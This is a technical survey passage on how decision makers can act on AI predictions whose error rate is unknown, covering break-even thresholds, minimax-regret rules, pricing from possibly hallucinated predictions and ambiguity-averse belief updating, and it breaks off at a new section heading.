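# Reliability of AI Predictions Whose Error Rate Is Unknown to Decision Makers

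## What changes when the error rate is unknown

When an AI system reads invoices, estimates prices or suggests diagnoses, someone has to decide what to do with its predictions, some of which are wrong. If decision makers could recognize the wrong predictions, they could discard them, and if they knew the error rate, they could quickly calculate whether to rely on the system at all. Often they can do neither. Statistics, economics and computer science each have methods for making decisions in this situation, but the methods lead to different choices because they assume different things about what the decision maker knows.

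In this section, the predictor is the AI system, and γ is its error rate, the probability that a prediction is wrong. The decision maker can follow a prediction or ignore it and do something else, called the fallback. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, mentions two possible fallbacks: abstaining, which may hand the case to a person or a larger model, and "safe" actions with a predictable but unspectacular outcome. Feedback is information received after a prediction about whether it was right. It may come immediately, after months, or only for predictions that somebody followed.

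In an invented example, a firm uses a predictor to read the amount due from scanned invoices. The fallback is a clerk who types the amount by hand. The feedback is a complaint from the supplier some weeks after the firm pays a wrong amount.

### Noise and hallucination

A reading can be wrong in two ways. The system may return 1,240 for an invoice amount of 1,246, a small error around the true value that is called measurement noise. It may also hallucinate, returning a plausible amount such as 3,815 that has no connection to this invoice.

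Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Randomly Wrong Signals*, put both into one model. They study a seller who has a machine-learning prediction s of the value v that a buyer places on a good:

s = v + ε, with probability 1 − γ
s = w, with probability γ

Here ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and w is a random draw that does not depend on v. This is a version of Huber's contamination model, which is standard in robust statistics and assumes that a fraction of the data comes from another source. The classical version leaves that source unspecified, but Lobel and colleagues assume that w comes from the same distribution as the true values of buyers in general. Without noise, hallucinated predictions as a group then have the same distribution as good ones, so γ cannot be inferred from the outputs alone.

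Noise and hallucination also call for different remedies. If noise is the only problem, the decision maker can move every prediction slightly toward the average. A small correction doesn't fix a hallucinated prediction, which belongs to another case, so the decision maker mostly has to choose whether to use the prediction at all. The best answer is more complicated when a seller is setting a price.

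People disagree about which responses count as errors. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as any response outside a set of likely responses that holds, say, 95% of the probability under the true process behind the data. By that definition, even a model that knew the process perfectly could hallucinate up to 5% of the time. In the paper's opening example, a language model labels a news snippet about canoeists 24 times. The correct label is "Sports", and six answers are wrong, so the paper gives a rate of 25%. But three of the six are "Olympics" and one is "Athletics". Someone who counts only the answers unrelated to the snippet would get two in 24, or about 8%. Both counts are valid, and a decision maker should choose between them by the loss involved. A prediction should count as wrong if following it causes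 the loss assigned to errors, while harmless noise can be included in the average value of a right prediction.

### The rule for a known rate

Suppose a right prediction gains G against the fallback and a wrong one loses L. Ignoring the predictor is then worth 0 by definition, and following it is worth, on average,

V(γ) = (1 − γ)G − γL = G − γ(G + L).

This is positive exactly when γ is below the break-even threshold, G/(G + L). Suppose a correct reading saves the firm 10 minutes of typing and a wrong one adds a net 90 minutes of correspondence. With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 10%, and each additional percentage point of error reduces the expected time saved by one minute per invoice.

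Medicine has had this rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived the probabilities of disease at which a doctor should withhold treatment, test first, or treat outright. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the result to say that, if no further test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting G for B and L for H gives the probability of being right that a predictor needs, which is 1/(1 + 10/90), or 90%. The formula holds only if B and H, or G and L, do not depend on the probability. The firm could also test first, by paying somebody to check a reading before using it.

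G and L both depend on how good the fallback is. If the clerk learns to type an invoice in 5 minutes instead of 10, G falls to 5, L rises to 95, and the threshold drops to 5%. The predictor may then no longer be worth following, even though it is as accurate as before.

### A rate of 2% or 30%

Now take away the knowledge of γ. The rate is either 2% or 30%. Perhaps the maker measured 2% on one type of invoice and 30% on another, and the firm cannot tell which type its own suppliers send. Following is worth

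V(2%) = 10 − 0.02 × 100 = +8
V(30%) = 10 − 0.30 × 100 = −20

per decision. The firm should follow in one case and ignore in the other, and it has to choose without knowing which case it is in.

A Bayesian decision maker assigns a probability to each error rate and maximizes the expected payoff. With even odds, the mean error rate is 16%, and following the prediction is worth 10 − 16 = −6, the average of +8 and −20, so the Bayesian declines. Only the mean matters for a single decision because V is linear in γ. An even chance of a 2% or a 30% error rate amounts to a 16% chance of error. The Bayesian follows the prediction once the probability of the low rate exceeds 5/7 (about 71%), because the mean is then below 10%.

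Someone who looks only at the worst possible payoff, a rule called maximin, compares −20 for following with 0 for ignoring and also declines. The trouble with maximin is that no evidence would ever change this choice. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) considers a policy maker whose data cannot fully settle whether a new policy beats the status quo, and proves that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. The same happens with the invoices. Suppose the firm plans to check a thousand readings and follow the next one only if all thousand are right. If the error rate is 30%, that plan still has an expected payoff very slightly below zero. Never following has a payoff of exactly zero, so maximin prefers it.

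Regret offers a less gloomy standard. It is the shortfall against the best that the decision maker could have done with knowledge they lacked, in this case knowledge of the rate. (A harsher benchmark would be somebody who knows which individual readings are wrong, and who would earn 9.8 rather than 8 at a rate of 2%.) The minimax-regret rule makes the largest possible regret as small as possible. Let the firm follow with probability p:

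- If the rate is 2%, an informed firm would earn 8 and this one earns 8p, so the regret is 8(1 − p).
- If the rate is 30%, an informed firm would earn 0 and this one earns −20p, so the regret is 20p.

As p rises, the regret at a 2% error rate falls and the regret at 30% grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 8(1 − p) = 20p gives p = 2/7 and a regret of 40/7, about 5.7, at either rate. Always ignoring the prediction risks a regret of 8, and always following it risks a regret of 20. No choice of p keeps the regret below 40/7 at both rates, because if the 2% rate had a probability of 5/7 and the 30% rate a probability of 2/7, the average regret would be 5/7 × 8(1 − p) + 2/7 × 20p = 40/7 for every p.

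Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the general formula for a planner who knows the welfare from the status quo but only bounds on the welfare from an innovation. The fraction of the population that should receive the innovation is the upper bound minus the status quo welfare, divided by the upper bound minus the lower bound. With an upper bound of 8, a status quo welfare of 0 and a lower bound of −20, the fraction is again 2/7.

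In Manski's version, the 2/7 would be a share of people rather than the probability used in the calculation above. The mathematics is the same, but the interpretation affects whether people would accept the answer. A firm with many invoices can follow the predictor on two in seven without concern. A hospital that did the same with patients would be treating similar cases differently, and Manski concedes that this violates equal treatment after the fact, although everyone had the same chance beforehand. For a single decision, the rule amounts to a lottery. If the firm refuses to use one, under minimax regret it should ignore the predictor, since its maximum regret is then 8 rather than 20. A Bayesian who gives the two error rates even odds would expect the 2/7 rule to lose 2/7 × 6, or about 1.7 per decision. The answer also depends on the bounds chosen for the error rate. If the bad rate were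 50% instead of 30%, following the predictor would be worth −40 at that rate and p would fall to 8/48, or 1/6, however unlikely anyone thought that rate was.

### When the spread matters

The Bayesian needed only the mean error rate because there was one decision and an agreed prior. With more than one decision, or without an agreed prior, the spread of belief about γ also matters.

The effect of not knowing the error rate is clearest when decisions are repeated and bring feedback. A firm certain that the rate is 16% has no reason to follow the predictions. A firm that considers 2% and 30% equally likely has the same mean, but it might follow them for a while to learn which is right, since it can stop if errors are frequent and keep earning 8 if they are not. Manski describes a school district that knows only that a new program yields between 0 and 4 completed years of high school, compared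 with 2.7 without it. Using minimax regret, the district assigns 32.5% of the first cohort to the program. As results arrive and the bounds narrow, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%, and no cohort makes a sacrifice for later ones.

Spread also matters without any learning if many decisions share one unknown rate. Suppose the firm puts 80% on the low rate, so that the mean is 7.6% and following is worth +2.4 per invoice, and commits to a thousand invoices at once. If the rate were known to be 7.6%, the total would be about +2,400, give or take about 800. With one shared unknown rate, the expected total is still +2,400, but there is a one-in-five chance of a total near −20,000, because a large batch averages out individual errors but not the uncertainty about the rate. A firm that could not survive such a loss may want to follow on only some of the invoices. In a related analysis,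 Manski finds that a Bayesian planner generically gives everyone the same treatment if welfare is linear, but may split the population if it is not.

The firm may also have no prior it could defend. Following the prediction is worth −3.2 if the firm assigns a 60% probability to the low error rate, and +2.4 if it assigns 80%. If the firm has no grounds for choosing between those probabilities, the Bayesian calculation has only replaced the difficulty of not knowing the error rate with the difficulty of choosing a prior.

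### Four states of ignorance

"Unknown" can therefore mean several things, and the right method depends on which.

| What the decision maker knows | Method | Choice for one invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A prior: even odds on 2% and 30% | Highest expected payoff | Ignore (0 against −6) |
| A range: γ between 2% and 30% | Minimax regret | Follow with probability 2/7; regret at most 5.7 |
| Nothing: γ between 0% and 100% | Minimax regret | Follow with probability 1/10; regret at most 9 |
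| An adversary chooses the errors | Guarantees for the best and worst case | Depends on how much loss is tolerable |

A full range from 2% to 30% gives the same answer as the two separate rates because regret is largest at one of the ends. With no information about the error rate, the payoff from following ranges from +10 to −90, so the firm solves 10(1 − p) = 90p and gets p = 1/10. In the no-information case, p always equals the break-even threshold, G/(G + L).

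An adversary is worse than an unknown error rate because an adversary can choose where the errors occur. In Lobel and colleagues' model, failures are random and unrelated to the buyer's value. An adversary could corrupt the readings only after the firm stops checking them, or only on the largest invoices. Assuming an adversary is useful even if no real one exists, because a guarantee that holds for the worst pattern of errors also holds for every other pattern.

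Computer scientists who design algorithms that use predictions of unknown quality usually work in this last setting, and they describe an algorithm by two numbers. Consistency is the performance it guarantees when the predictions are right. Robustness is the performance it guarantees when they are worthless or as bad as possible. Following with probability p has a consistency of 10p and a robustness of −90p, so at p = 2/7 the firm gets about 2.9 at best and −25.7 at worst. Here p serves as a trust parameter, a number set by the decision maker that fixes how strongly the predictions influence the decision. No estimate of γ enters anywhere. (Simeone uses both words differently: consistency for stable output over repeated runs, robustness for how performance suffers when conditions change.)

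Much of the difficulty would go away if the predictor attached a trustworthy probability to each output. A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 98% of the readings it marks "98% sure" are right. Simeone shows that, among all policies that use only a calibrated predictor's output, acting as if the stated probabilities were true is optimal on average. But a calibrated predictor can still be wrong often, and two with the same error rate can differ in usefulness. Suppose a calibrated predictor is wrong 16% of the time and marks half its readings 98% and the other half 70%. The firm follows the first half, ignores the rest, and gains an average of 4 minutes per invoice across all invoices. Another predictor with the same error rate marks every reading 84%, and the firm never uses it, although it is just as well calibrated. The firm also has to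 find out from data whether a given predictor is calibrated.

Several kinds of evidence are relevant here, and each has different uses. A mathematical proof shows what a rule guarantees if its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold. Statistical methods estimate γ from a sample of checked outputs, with a margin of error that is valid for cases like those in the sample. Tests on recorded data and in simulation allow a fair comparison of rules because the right answers are known, but the cases have been selected or made up. Experiments with people show how users judge a predictor's accuracy and whether they rely on it when they should. Only observation of deployed systems can show how often predictors err in actual use, but there is seldom a record of what the fallback would have achieved.

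## Theory of a single decision: setting a price from a doubtful prediction

The firm with the scanned invoices could only follow a reading or ignore it. A seller who sets a price has more options, because the price can lie anywhere between what the prediction suggests and what the seller would charge without one. The seller can therefore hedge within a single decision, without waiting for feedback. Lobel and colleagues work out how to do this in the October 2026 version of their paper.

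A seller offers one item to one buyer, whose value v comes from a known distribution, the prior. The seller sees a prediction s and posts a price p, and the buyer accepts if v is at least p. To get exact results, Lobel and colleagues first leave out measurement noise, so the prediction is either exactly v or, with probability γ, a hallucination drawn independently from the prior. The fallback is the monopoly price, which maximizes average revenue over the prior. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (the uniform prior), the item sells at price p with probability 1 − p, so average revenue is p(1 − p). The monopoly price is therefore 1/2, with average revenue of 1/4.

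Because right and hallucinated predictions have the same distribution, the chance of a hallucination is γ whatever s is. Write Rev(p) for what a price p earns on average from a buyer drawn from the prior. After seeing s, the seller expects to earn

(1 − γ)p + γRev(p), if p ≤ s
γRev(p), if p > s

because a price above s sells only if the prediction is a hallucination.

### The best price at a known error rate

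Suppose the prior is uniform and γ is 80%. For a low prediction s, the best price above s is 1/2, which earns 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. A price p at or below s earns p − 0.8p², which increases until p = 0.625. Charging s therefore beats charging 1/2 once s − 0.8s² exceeds 0.2, which happens just above s = 0.25. So the seller charges 1/2 for predictions below 0.25, the prediction itself from 0.25 to 0.625, and 0.625 for anything higher.

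Lobel and colleagues prove that the best price has at most four regimes of this kind if the prior has a smooth, log-concave density, as the uniform and many single-peaked distributions do. (A mixture of two such distributions can produce five.) Their illustration of all four uses γ = 77% and a prior in which high values are rare: the density falls in a straight line from 2 at v = 0 to zero at v = 1. Solving for the boundaries gives:

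- Ignore, for s below about 0.14. The seller charges the monopoly price, 1/3. Even if the prediction is right, following it earns very little, so the seller does better to bet that it is wrong.
- Follow, from 0.14 to 0.56. The seller charges s. A right prediction is now worth enough to secure the sale, and s is still a reasonable price for an ordinary buyer.
- Cap, from 0.56 to 0.88. The seller charges 0.56. This is well above the monopoly price, because there is a 23% chance that the buyer would certainly pay it, but a higher price would sell to too few ordinary buyers.
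- Follow again, above 0.88. The seller charges s.

In the fourth regime, the seller follows a very high prediction because the average gain exceeds the average loss. At s = 0.95, raising the price from 0.56 to 0.95 gains 0.090 on average from the chance that the prediction is right and loses 0.082 from the chance that it is a hallucination. At s = 0.80, raising the price to 0.80 would gain 0.055 and lose 0.059. The gain keeps growing with s, but the loss can never exceed the roughly 0.084 that the seller earns from ordinary buyers at the capped price. With a uniform prior, high-value buyers are common enough that the loss always outweighs the gain, so the fourth regime never appears.

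The resulting price can fall as the prediction rises. A buyer with a prediction of 0.10 faces a price of 0.33, while one with a prediction of 0.20 faces a price of 0.20. Correcting for ordinary measurement noise never has this effect, because it only moves predictions toward the average.

A seller who used Roger Myerson's textbook formula could go badly wrong here, because the formula assumes a smooth distribution of values and an exact prediction puts a lump of probability on the single value s. Suppose the prior is uniform, γ is tiny and the prediction is just under 1/2. Naive use of the formula then gives a price of 1/2. The buyer's value is almost certainly s, so the seller would lose nearly every sale by charging a fraction of a cent too much.

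The four regimes apply to one buyer. With several bidders, a seller might use each bidder's best single-buyer price as that bidder's reserve, the minimum bid that counts. Lobel and colleagues find that at low error rates this often earns less than using the raw predictions as reserves. For two bidders, they prove that lifting the cap for the bidder with the higher prediction is enough to earn at least as much as the raw predictions would, whatever the two predictions are. The seller loses less revenue by pricing one bidder out when another may still buy.

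### The price when the error rate could be anything

Now suppose the seller knows the prior but knows only that γ lies between 0 and 1. Lobel and colleagues choose the price that minimizes the largest regret relative to a seller who sees the same prediction and also knows γ.

For a fixed s, the uninformed seller's regret is largest either at γ = 0, where the prediction is certainly right, or at γ = 1, where it is certainly a hallucination, so only these two cases need checking. At any given price, expected revenue is a straight line in γ. The informed seller picks the best price at each γ, so their revenue follows the upper edge of all these lines, which is a convex curve (its slope never decreases). The uninformed seller's revenue is one of the lines. Regret is the difference between the two, and subtracting a line from a convex curve leaves a convex curve, which is highest at one end of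 the interval.

At γ = 0, an informed seller would charge s and earn s. The regret from charging p is s − p if p is at most s, and s if p is higher, because the buyer then does not buy. At γ = 1, an informed seller would charge the monopoly price and earn M, so the regret is M − Rev(p).

If the prediction is above the monopoly price, cutting the price below s increases the regret at γ = 0 and reduces the regret at γ = 1. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

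s − p = M − Rev(p).

If the prediction s is below the monopoly price, the seller only needs to consider charging one of those two prices. If the seller charges s, the regret is zero when the prediction is right and M − Rev(s) when it is a hallucination. If the seller charges the monopoly price, the regret is s when the prediction is right and zero when it is a hallucination. The seller therefore ignores the prediction if s is less than M − Rev(s) and follows it otherwise.

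With the uniform prior, M = 1/4 and Rev(p) = p(1 − p). The seller switches from ignoring the prediction s to following it where s = 1/4 − s(1 − s), which gives s = 1 − √3/2, about 0.134. For predictions above 1/2, the equation s − p = 1/4 − p + p² reduces to p² = s − 1/4. The rule is to charge 1/2 for predictions up to 0.134, s for predictions from there up to 1/2, and √(s − 1/4) for predictions above 1/2.

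| Prediction | Price | Regret if right (γ = 0) | Regret if hallucinated (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 0.80 | 0.742 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 1.00 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

At s = 0.80, following the prediction could lead to a regret of as much as 0.09, and ignoring it could lead to 0.30. A price of 0.742 limits the regret to 0.058, and the regret is much smaller between the two extremes of γ. It is about 0.013 at γ = 50% and zero at γ = 67%, because an informed seller would also charge 0.742 there.

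The cap now rises with the prediction, and the seller no longer follows very high predictions. A seller who knows that γ is 77% can risk a very high price because the loss from a hallucination has a weight of only 77%, but a seller who cannot rule out γ = 1 must give that loss its full weight. Charging exactly s leaves all the regret on one side, so a small price cut always helps, however high the prediction. With the falling-density prior and a prediction of 0.95, the price drops from 0.95 to about 0.83. The discount equals M − Rev(p), so it can never be larger than the monopoly revenue.

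The minimax-regret price also depends on fewer assumptions than the price for a known γ. Lobel and colleagues note that if hallucinations come from a different distribution than real values, the seller only has to replace γ with an adjusted probability that depends on s. For instance, if the predictor tends to hallucinate round numbers, a round prediction is more likely to be a hallucination. The minimax-regret price already allows for every probability between 0 and 1, so the seller doesn't need to know the distribution of hallucinations, provided they are unrelated to the buyer's value. An error rate that varies with the buyer's value is harder to handle. In an appendix, Lobel and colleagues let the predictor fail more often on rare values, and the seller then also has to change the distribution used for the hallucination case.

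Lobel and colleagues look for a single price, but for low predictions a lottery like the one in the invoice example does better. At s = 0.10, a seller who follows the prediction with probability 5/13 and otherwise charges 1/2 has a regret of about 0.062 at either extreme, whereas the best single price has a regret of 0.10 at one of them. For predictions above 1/2, lotteries don't help with a uniform prior, because charging the average of two prices earns more from ordinary buyers than choosing between them at random.

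The convexity argument works for any range of error rates, and a narrower range can remove the problem. With a uniform prior and the earlier range of 2% to 30%, a seller who knows γ follows every prediction above 0.077 at every rate in that range. Not knowing the rate therefore costs the seller nothing unless the prediction is very low. The same range created a dilemma for the invoice firm because a wrong reading cost it nine times what a right one saved, whereas an overpriced item costs the seller one sale.

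#### A default of 50%

A seller who finds the minimax calculation too laborious could set the price as if γ were 50%. Under both rules, the seller switches from ignoring the prediction to following it at the same predicted value, because assuming even odds also gives the two extreme cases equal weight. Lobel and colleagues compare prices designed for error rates of 10%, 50% and 90% and find that the 50% price performs well whatever the true rate is. The following figures give the regret for the uniform prior, averaged over all predictions.

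| Price rule | Average regret at γ = 0 | Average regret at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 10% | 0.000 | 0.077 |
| Designed for 50% | 0.009 | 0.058 |
| Designed for 90% | 0.148 | 0.004 |
| Designed for 63% | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Minimax regret for each prediction | 0.034 | 0.042 |

For scale, an informed seller earns 0.50 on average at γ = 0 and 0.25 at γ = 1. The 50% price has a worst average regret of 0.058, which is not far from the minimax price's 0.042 and much lower than the 0.148 of a price designed for 90%. It is less safe for individual high predictions because it has no cap under a uniform prior. The seller charges 1.00 to a buyer whose predicted value is 1.00, and loses the whole monopoly revenue of 0.25 if that prediction is a hallucination.

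The price designed for 63% has the lowest worst-case average regret of any rule, including the minimax price. The minimax price protects the seller separately at each prediction, as if γ could be 0 for one buyer and 1 for the next. A seller with many buyers and one predictor faces the same γ for every buyer, and can accept more regret on some predictions to reduce it on others. For that seller, the best rule is to set prices using a well-chosen fixed guess at γ, although the 63% figure is specific to the uniform prior.

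### When right predictions are slightly off

All these results assume that a right prediction is exactly right, which no real predictor achieves. If s = v + ε, where ε is a small, symmetric error, then a seller who charges s asks more than the buyer will pay whenever ε is positive, which is half the time. Shrinking the error doesn't help, because a price that is even a cent too high loses the sale.

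Lobel and colleagues prove that, as the noise shrinks toward zero, the revenue lost by using the noise-free price stays at or above

(1 − γ)/2 × the average of v over the follow regimes,

where buyers outside those regimes count as zero. With a uniform prior and γ = 30%, this comes to about 0.17, out of the roughly 0.40 that the price would earn without noise.

The repair is to charge a little less than the prediction wherever the rule says to follow it. For a known γ, Lobel and colleagues subtract a buffer

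τ = σ√(2 log(b/σ)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, b is the highest possible value and the logarithm is natural. They leave the ignore and cap prices alone. For b = 1 and σ = 0.01, the buffer is about 0.03, or three standard deviations. The seller gives up 0.03 on each sale and loses only about one sale in 800 to noise.

They also prove that the buffered price comes within (2 + 11bf)τ of the best possible revenue, where f is the highest point of the prior's density. The bound shows that the loss goes to zero as the noise does, but it is too loose to reassure a seller whose prediction is noisy. In the example with σ = 0.01, it allows a loss of 0.39, which is nearly all the available revenue. The numerical results are more useful. At γ = 30%, with three different priors and a buffer tuned to each prior and noise level, the buffered price earned within 10 to 15% of the best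 possible revenue.

The proofs about noise take γ as given, and the minimax price assumes there is no noise, so Lobel and colleagues have no theorem for a seller who faces both noise and an unknown γ. Once the seller has seen s, expected revenue is still a straight line in the probability that s is a hallucination, so the largest regret still occurs at one of the two extremes. A computer could therefore find the best price for a known σ, but this would not give a simple formula with a guarantee.

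In the uniform example, the minimax price for predictions above about 0.70 is already more than 0.03 below the prediction, so the hedge against hallucination also protects the seller from noise with σ = 0.01. The danger seems to lie between 0.134 and 1/2, where the minimax price equals the prediction and the seller would lose half the sales to buyers whose predictions were nearly right. Subtracting the buffer in that range might help, but nobody has proved a bound or tested it.

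Protecting against error always sacrifices some performance when the prediction is correct, as the 0.03 discount illustrates. *Auctions with Price Predictions* (2026) contains a general result of this kind for guarantees based on a single predicted price. If one plots the guaranteed performance against the size of the error on a logarithmic scale, the area under the curve must be finite. Covering a wider range of errors therefore lowers the guarantee for a perfect prediction.

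### Hiding the prediction from the buyer

*Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) considers the same two cases, in which the prediction is either exact or a hallucination drawn independently from the prior. It assigns no probability to either case and measures performance by two ratios. A pricing scheme has consistency C if it earns at least C × v from every buyer whose prediction is right. It has robustness R if it earns on average at least R times the monopoly revenue when the predictions are hallucinations.

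The choice of standard makes a large difference. With a uniform prior, the minimax-regret price earns on average 93% of the informed seller's revenue when predictions are right and 83% when they are hallucinations. Yet its consistency is zero, because the seller charges 1/2 to buyers with predictions below 0.134, who don't buy when the prediction is right. These buyers would have paid very little, so losing them barely reduces average revenue. But consistency is a ratio that has to hold for every buyer, so losing a sale worth 0.10 lowers it as much as losing one worth 0.90.

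A seller can get any combination with C + R = 1 by charging s with probability C and the monopoly price otherwise. Tang and colleagues treat this as the limit for a disclosed prediction, one that the buyer sees or can infer from the price. They don't prove the limit, but an example shows why it must hold if the guarantee has to apply to every prior. Suppose 999 buyers in 1,000 value the item at 1 and the other values it at 1,000,000. The monopoly price is 1,000,000, which earns 1,000 on average. The prediction is nearly always 1, and when it is, the seller must charge at most 1 with probability at least C to have consistency C. If the prediction was a hallucination, those low prices earn at most 1 instead of an average of 1,000, so R can hardly exceed 1 − C.

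Most priors allow better guarantees than this. Tang and colleagues mention a known result that charging a random draw from the prior earns at least half the monopoly revenue if the prior is regular, a technical condition that Lobel and colleagues also assume. A seller with a regular prior can therefore charge the disclosed prediction and get C = 1 and R of at least 1/2. For the uniform prior, R is 2/3. The limit of C + R = 1 applies when a seller wants one guarantee that holds for every prior, including very strange ones.

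Hiding the prediction allows better guarantees even then. Tang and colleagues prove that for any prior the seller can reach about 0.822 on both measures at once, and that no higher pair of equal guarantees is possible for all priors. In general, the greatest robustness available at consistency C is the smallest value, over all β > 0, of

(1 + β) − C(β + β²) ln(1 + 1/β).

For the hardest priors, revenue rises with the price to a peak and then falls linearly with slope −β. At C = 1, the formula gives R = 1/2.

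#### Guess for a discount

The mechanism for C = 1 is simple enough to follow step by step:

1. The seller sees s and sets a default price, the one that earns most from ordinary buyers among all prices of at least s. The buyer sees neither number.
2. The buyer guesses s.
3. If the guess is correct, the price drops to s. Otherwise the default price stands.
4. The buyer sees the price and decides whether to buy.

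With the uniform prior and s = 0.30, the default price is 0.50. If the prediction is right, the buyer's value is 0.30. She guesses 0.30, gets the discount and pays her full value. She gains nothing, but Tang and colleagues assume that an indifferent buyer buys. If the prediction is a hallucination, the buyer's value is some other number, such as 0.70. Her guess is then almost certainly wrong, and she pays the monopoly price of 0.50.

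Hallucinations cost the seller at most half the monopoly revenue. Let q be the share of buyers who would pay the monopoly price. With probability 1 − q, a hallucinated prediction falls below the monopoly price, the default is the monopoly price, and the seller loses nothing. With probability q, the prediction is above the monopoly price, and the seller still earns at least half the monopoly revenue on average. The seller's expected revenue is therefore at least 1 − q/2 of the monopoly revenue, which is never less than 1/2. With the uniform prior, the exact fraction is 5/6, compared with 2/3 for charging the disclosed prediction.

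For some priors the seller can have both guarantees in full. With the uniform prior, the seller sets the price equal to s and makes the buyer decide whether to buy before she sees it. If she knows the prediction is right, she expects to pay exactly her value and agrees. If she knows it is a hallucination, she expects to pay 1/2 on average and agrees only if her value is at least 1/2, as she would at the monopoly price. So C = R = 1. A version with guessing achieves the same for every prior whose mean is no higher than its monopoly price.

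#### Does the buyer know?

These results assume that the buyer knows whether the seller's prediction is right. Tang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that buyers know what they have revealed. A buyer who logged in, accepted tracking and described her needs to a chatbot can infer that the seller has a good prediction, while one who browsed anonymously can infer that it is generic.

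That argument is reasonable for predictions that fail for lack of data. It is much weaker for hallucinations, where the predictor may have all the relevant data and still return somebody else's value. The buyer knows the input data but cannot see whether the output is connected to it. At best, she has a better estimate of γ than the seller does.

The schemes differ in how much they depend on the buyer knowing whether the prediction is right. In guess-for-a-discount, a buyer who doesn't know can guess her own value. She gets the discount if the prediction is right and faces the default price she would have faced anyway if it is wrong, so the seller earns the same revenue as with an informed buyer. If the seller instead commits to a hidden price and the prior is uniform, an uninformed buyer who thinks a hallucination is possible agrees only if her value is at least 1/2. Even when the predictions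 are right, the seller then loses every buyer whose value is below 1/2, and average revenue falls from 0.50 to 0.375.

Buyers also have to trust the seller. Lobel and colleagues show that, in their model, a seller free to use a hidden prediction in any way could extract the buyer's entire value by punishing reports that don't match it. They consider such schemes not credible because nobody else can check the prediction, so they study only disclosed predictions. Guess-for-a-discount is milder but has a related weakness. After a wrong guess, the seller concludes that the prediction was a hallucination and would like to switch to the monopoly price. If buyers expected that, a buyer whose value was correctly predicted to be 0.80 would guess wrong on purpose and pay the monopoly price of 0.50. The seller needs a way to fix the price beforehand, such as a sealed record that the buyer can open later.

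Measurement noise does as much damage here as it did to the posted price. If an otherwise right prediction is off by even a cent, the buyer who guesses her own value misses the discount. With a uniform prior, she then faces a default price of either 1/2, which she won't pay if her value is lower, or the noisy prediction, which is above her value half the time. Accepting guesses within a small margin might fix this, as the buffer does for a posted price. But Tang and colleagues prove their guarantees only for predictions that are exact or unrelated to the buyer. They leave open mixtures of the two, which would connect their model to one with an error rate.

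## Theory of belief: what to conclude from a source of unknown quality

A seller can hedge a doubtful prediction by adjusting a single price. But the same prediction often informs several decisions, some not yet foreseen, and the decision maker first needs a belief about the case at hand. Bayes' rule gives a single belief when the error rate is known, but a different belief for each possible rate when only a range is known. Theorists disagree about how to use the resulting set of beliefs.

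### Judging by the worst probability

One tradition keeps the set and judges every option by the least favorable probability in it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave this rule its foundation. They define the value of an option c as

U(c) = min E_p[u(c)], taken over all p in P,

where P is the set of probability distributions that the decision maker considers possible and u is utility. If P contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. The maximin firm with the invoices was using the same formula, with one distribution for an error rate of 2% and another for 30%.

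Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they used the formula. These axioms differ from the standard ones mainly in how they treat mixtures. In the standard theory, someone who prefers f to g must still prefer f after mixing both with any third option h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if h has the same outcome in every state. If h's outcome varies between states, it may offset the ambiguity in one option but not the other, so a cautious person can reasonably switch to preferring the mixture with g.

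In *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing*, Epstein and Schneider (2004) apply the rule to signals of unknown precision. In their example, an urn holds one "coin ball", which is black or white depending on a fair coin toss, and n other balls, half of them black and half white. A player sees one randomly drawn ball, then bets on the color of the coin ball. After a black draw, the probability that the coin ball is black is (n/2 + 1)/(n + 1). One urn has n = 4, and a second has either n = 2 or n = 6, but the player isn't told how likely each value is.

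The draw behaves exactly like a predictor that hallucinates. With probability 1/(n + 1) it is the coin ball, and otherwise it is a ball whose color is unrelated to the coin ball's. Someone who doesn't know n therefore doesn't know whether the hallucination probability is 2/3 or 6/7.

| Ball drawn | Chance of a black coin ball, n = 4 | Same, n = 2 or 6 | Worst-case value of a $1 bet on black, n = 2 or 6 |
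|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/2 | 1/2 | $0.50 |
| Black | 3/5 | 4/7 or 2/3 | $0.57 |
| White | 2/5 | 1/3 or 3/7 | $0.33 |

For a player who has bet on black, a black draw is good news, and in the worst case it is weak evidence (n = 6). A white draw is bad news, and in the worst case it is strong evidence (n = 2). A player who assumes the worst case therefore values the bet 7 cents higher after a black draw and 17 cents lower after a white one.

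A player who has bet on white treats the same black draw as precise, because it is now bad news. No single belief about n can produce both readings. Let x be the probability that n = 2. A player who prefers the urn with n = 4 for a bet on black must think x is below 3/10, and one who prefers it for a bet on white must think x is above 3/10. A worst-case reasoner prefers that urn for both bets.

The ambiguity lowers the value of the bet even before the draw. Black and white draws are equally likely, so for a player who expects to see a draw, the bet on black is worth on average (0.57 + 0.33)/2, or about $0.45, instead of $0.50. Epstein and Schneider use this effect to explain why investors might demand a discount on assets that attract news of doubtful quality. They also fit their model to the stock market after September 11, 2001, when prices kept falling for a week after trading resumed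 and then gradually recovered. That much bad news would have been very unlikely if investors had known it to be precise, and it should hardly have moved prices if they had known it to be imprecise. But the model's good description of frightened investors is only a weak reason to act as they did.

### When information widens belief

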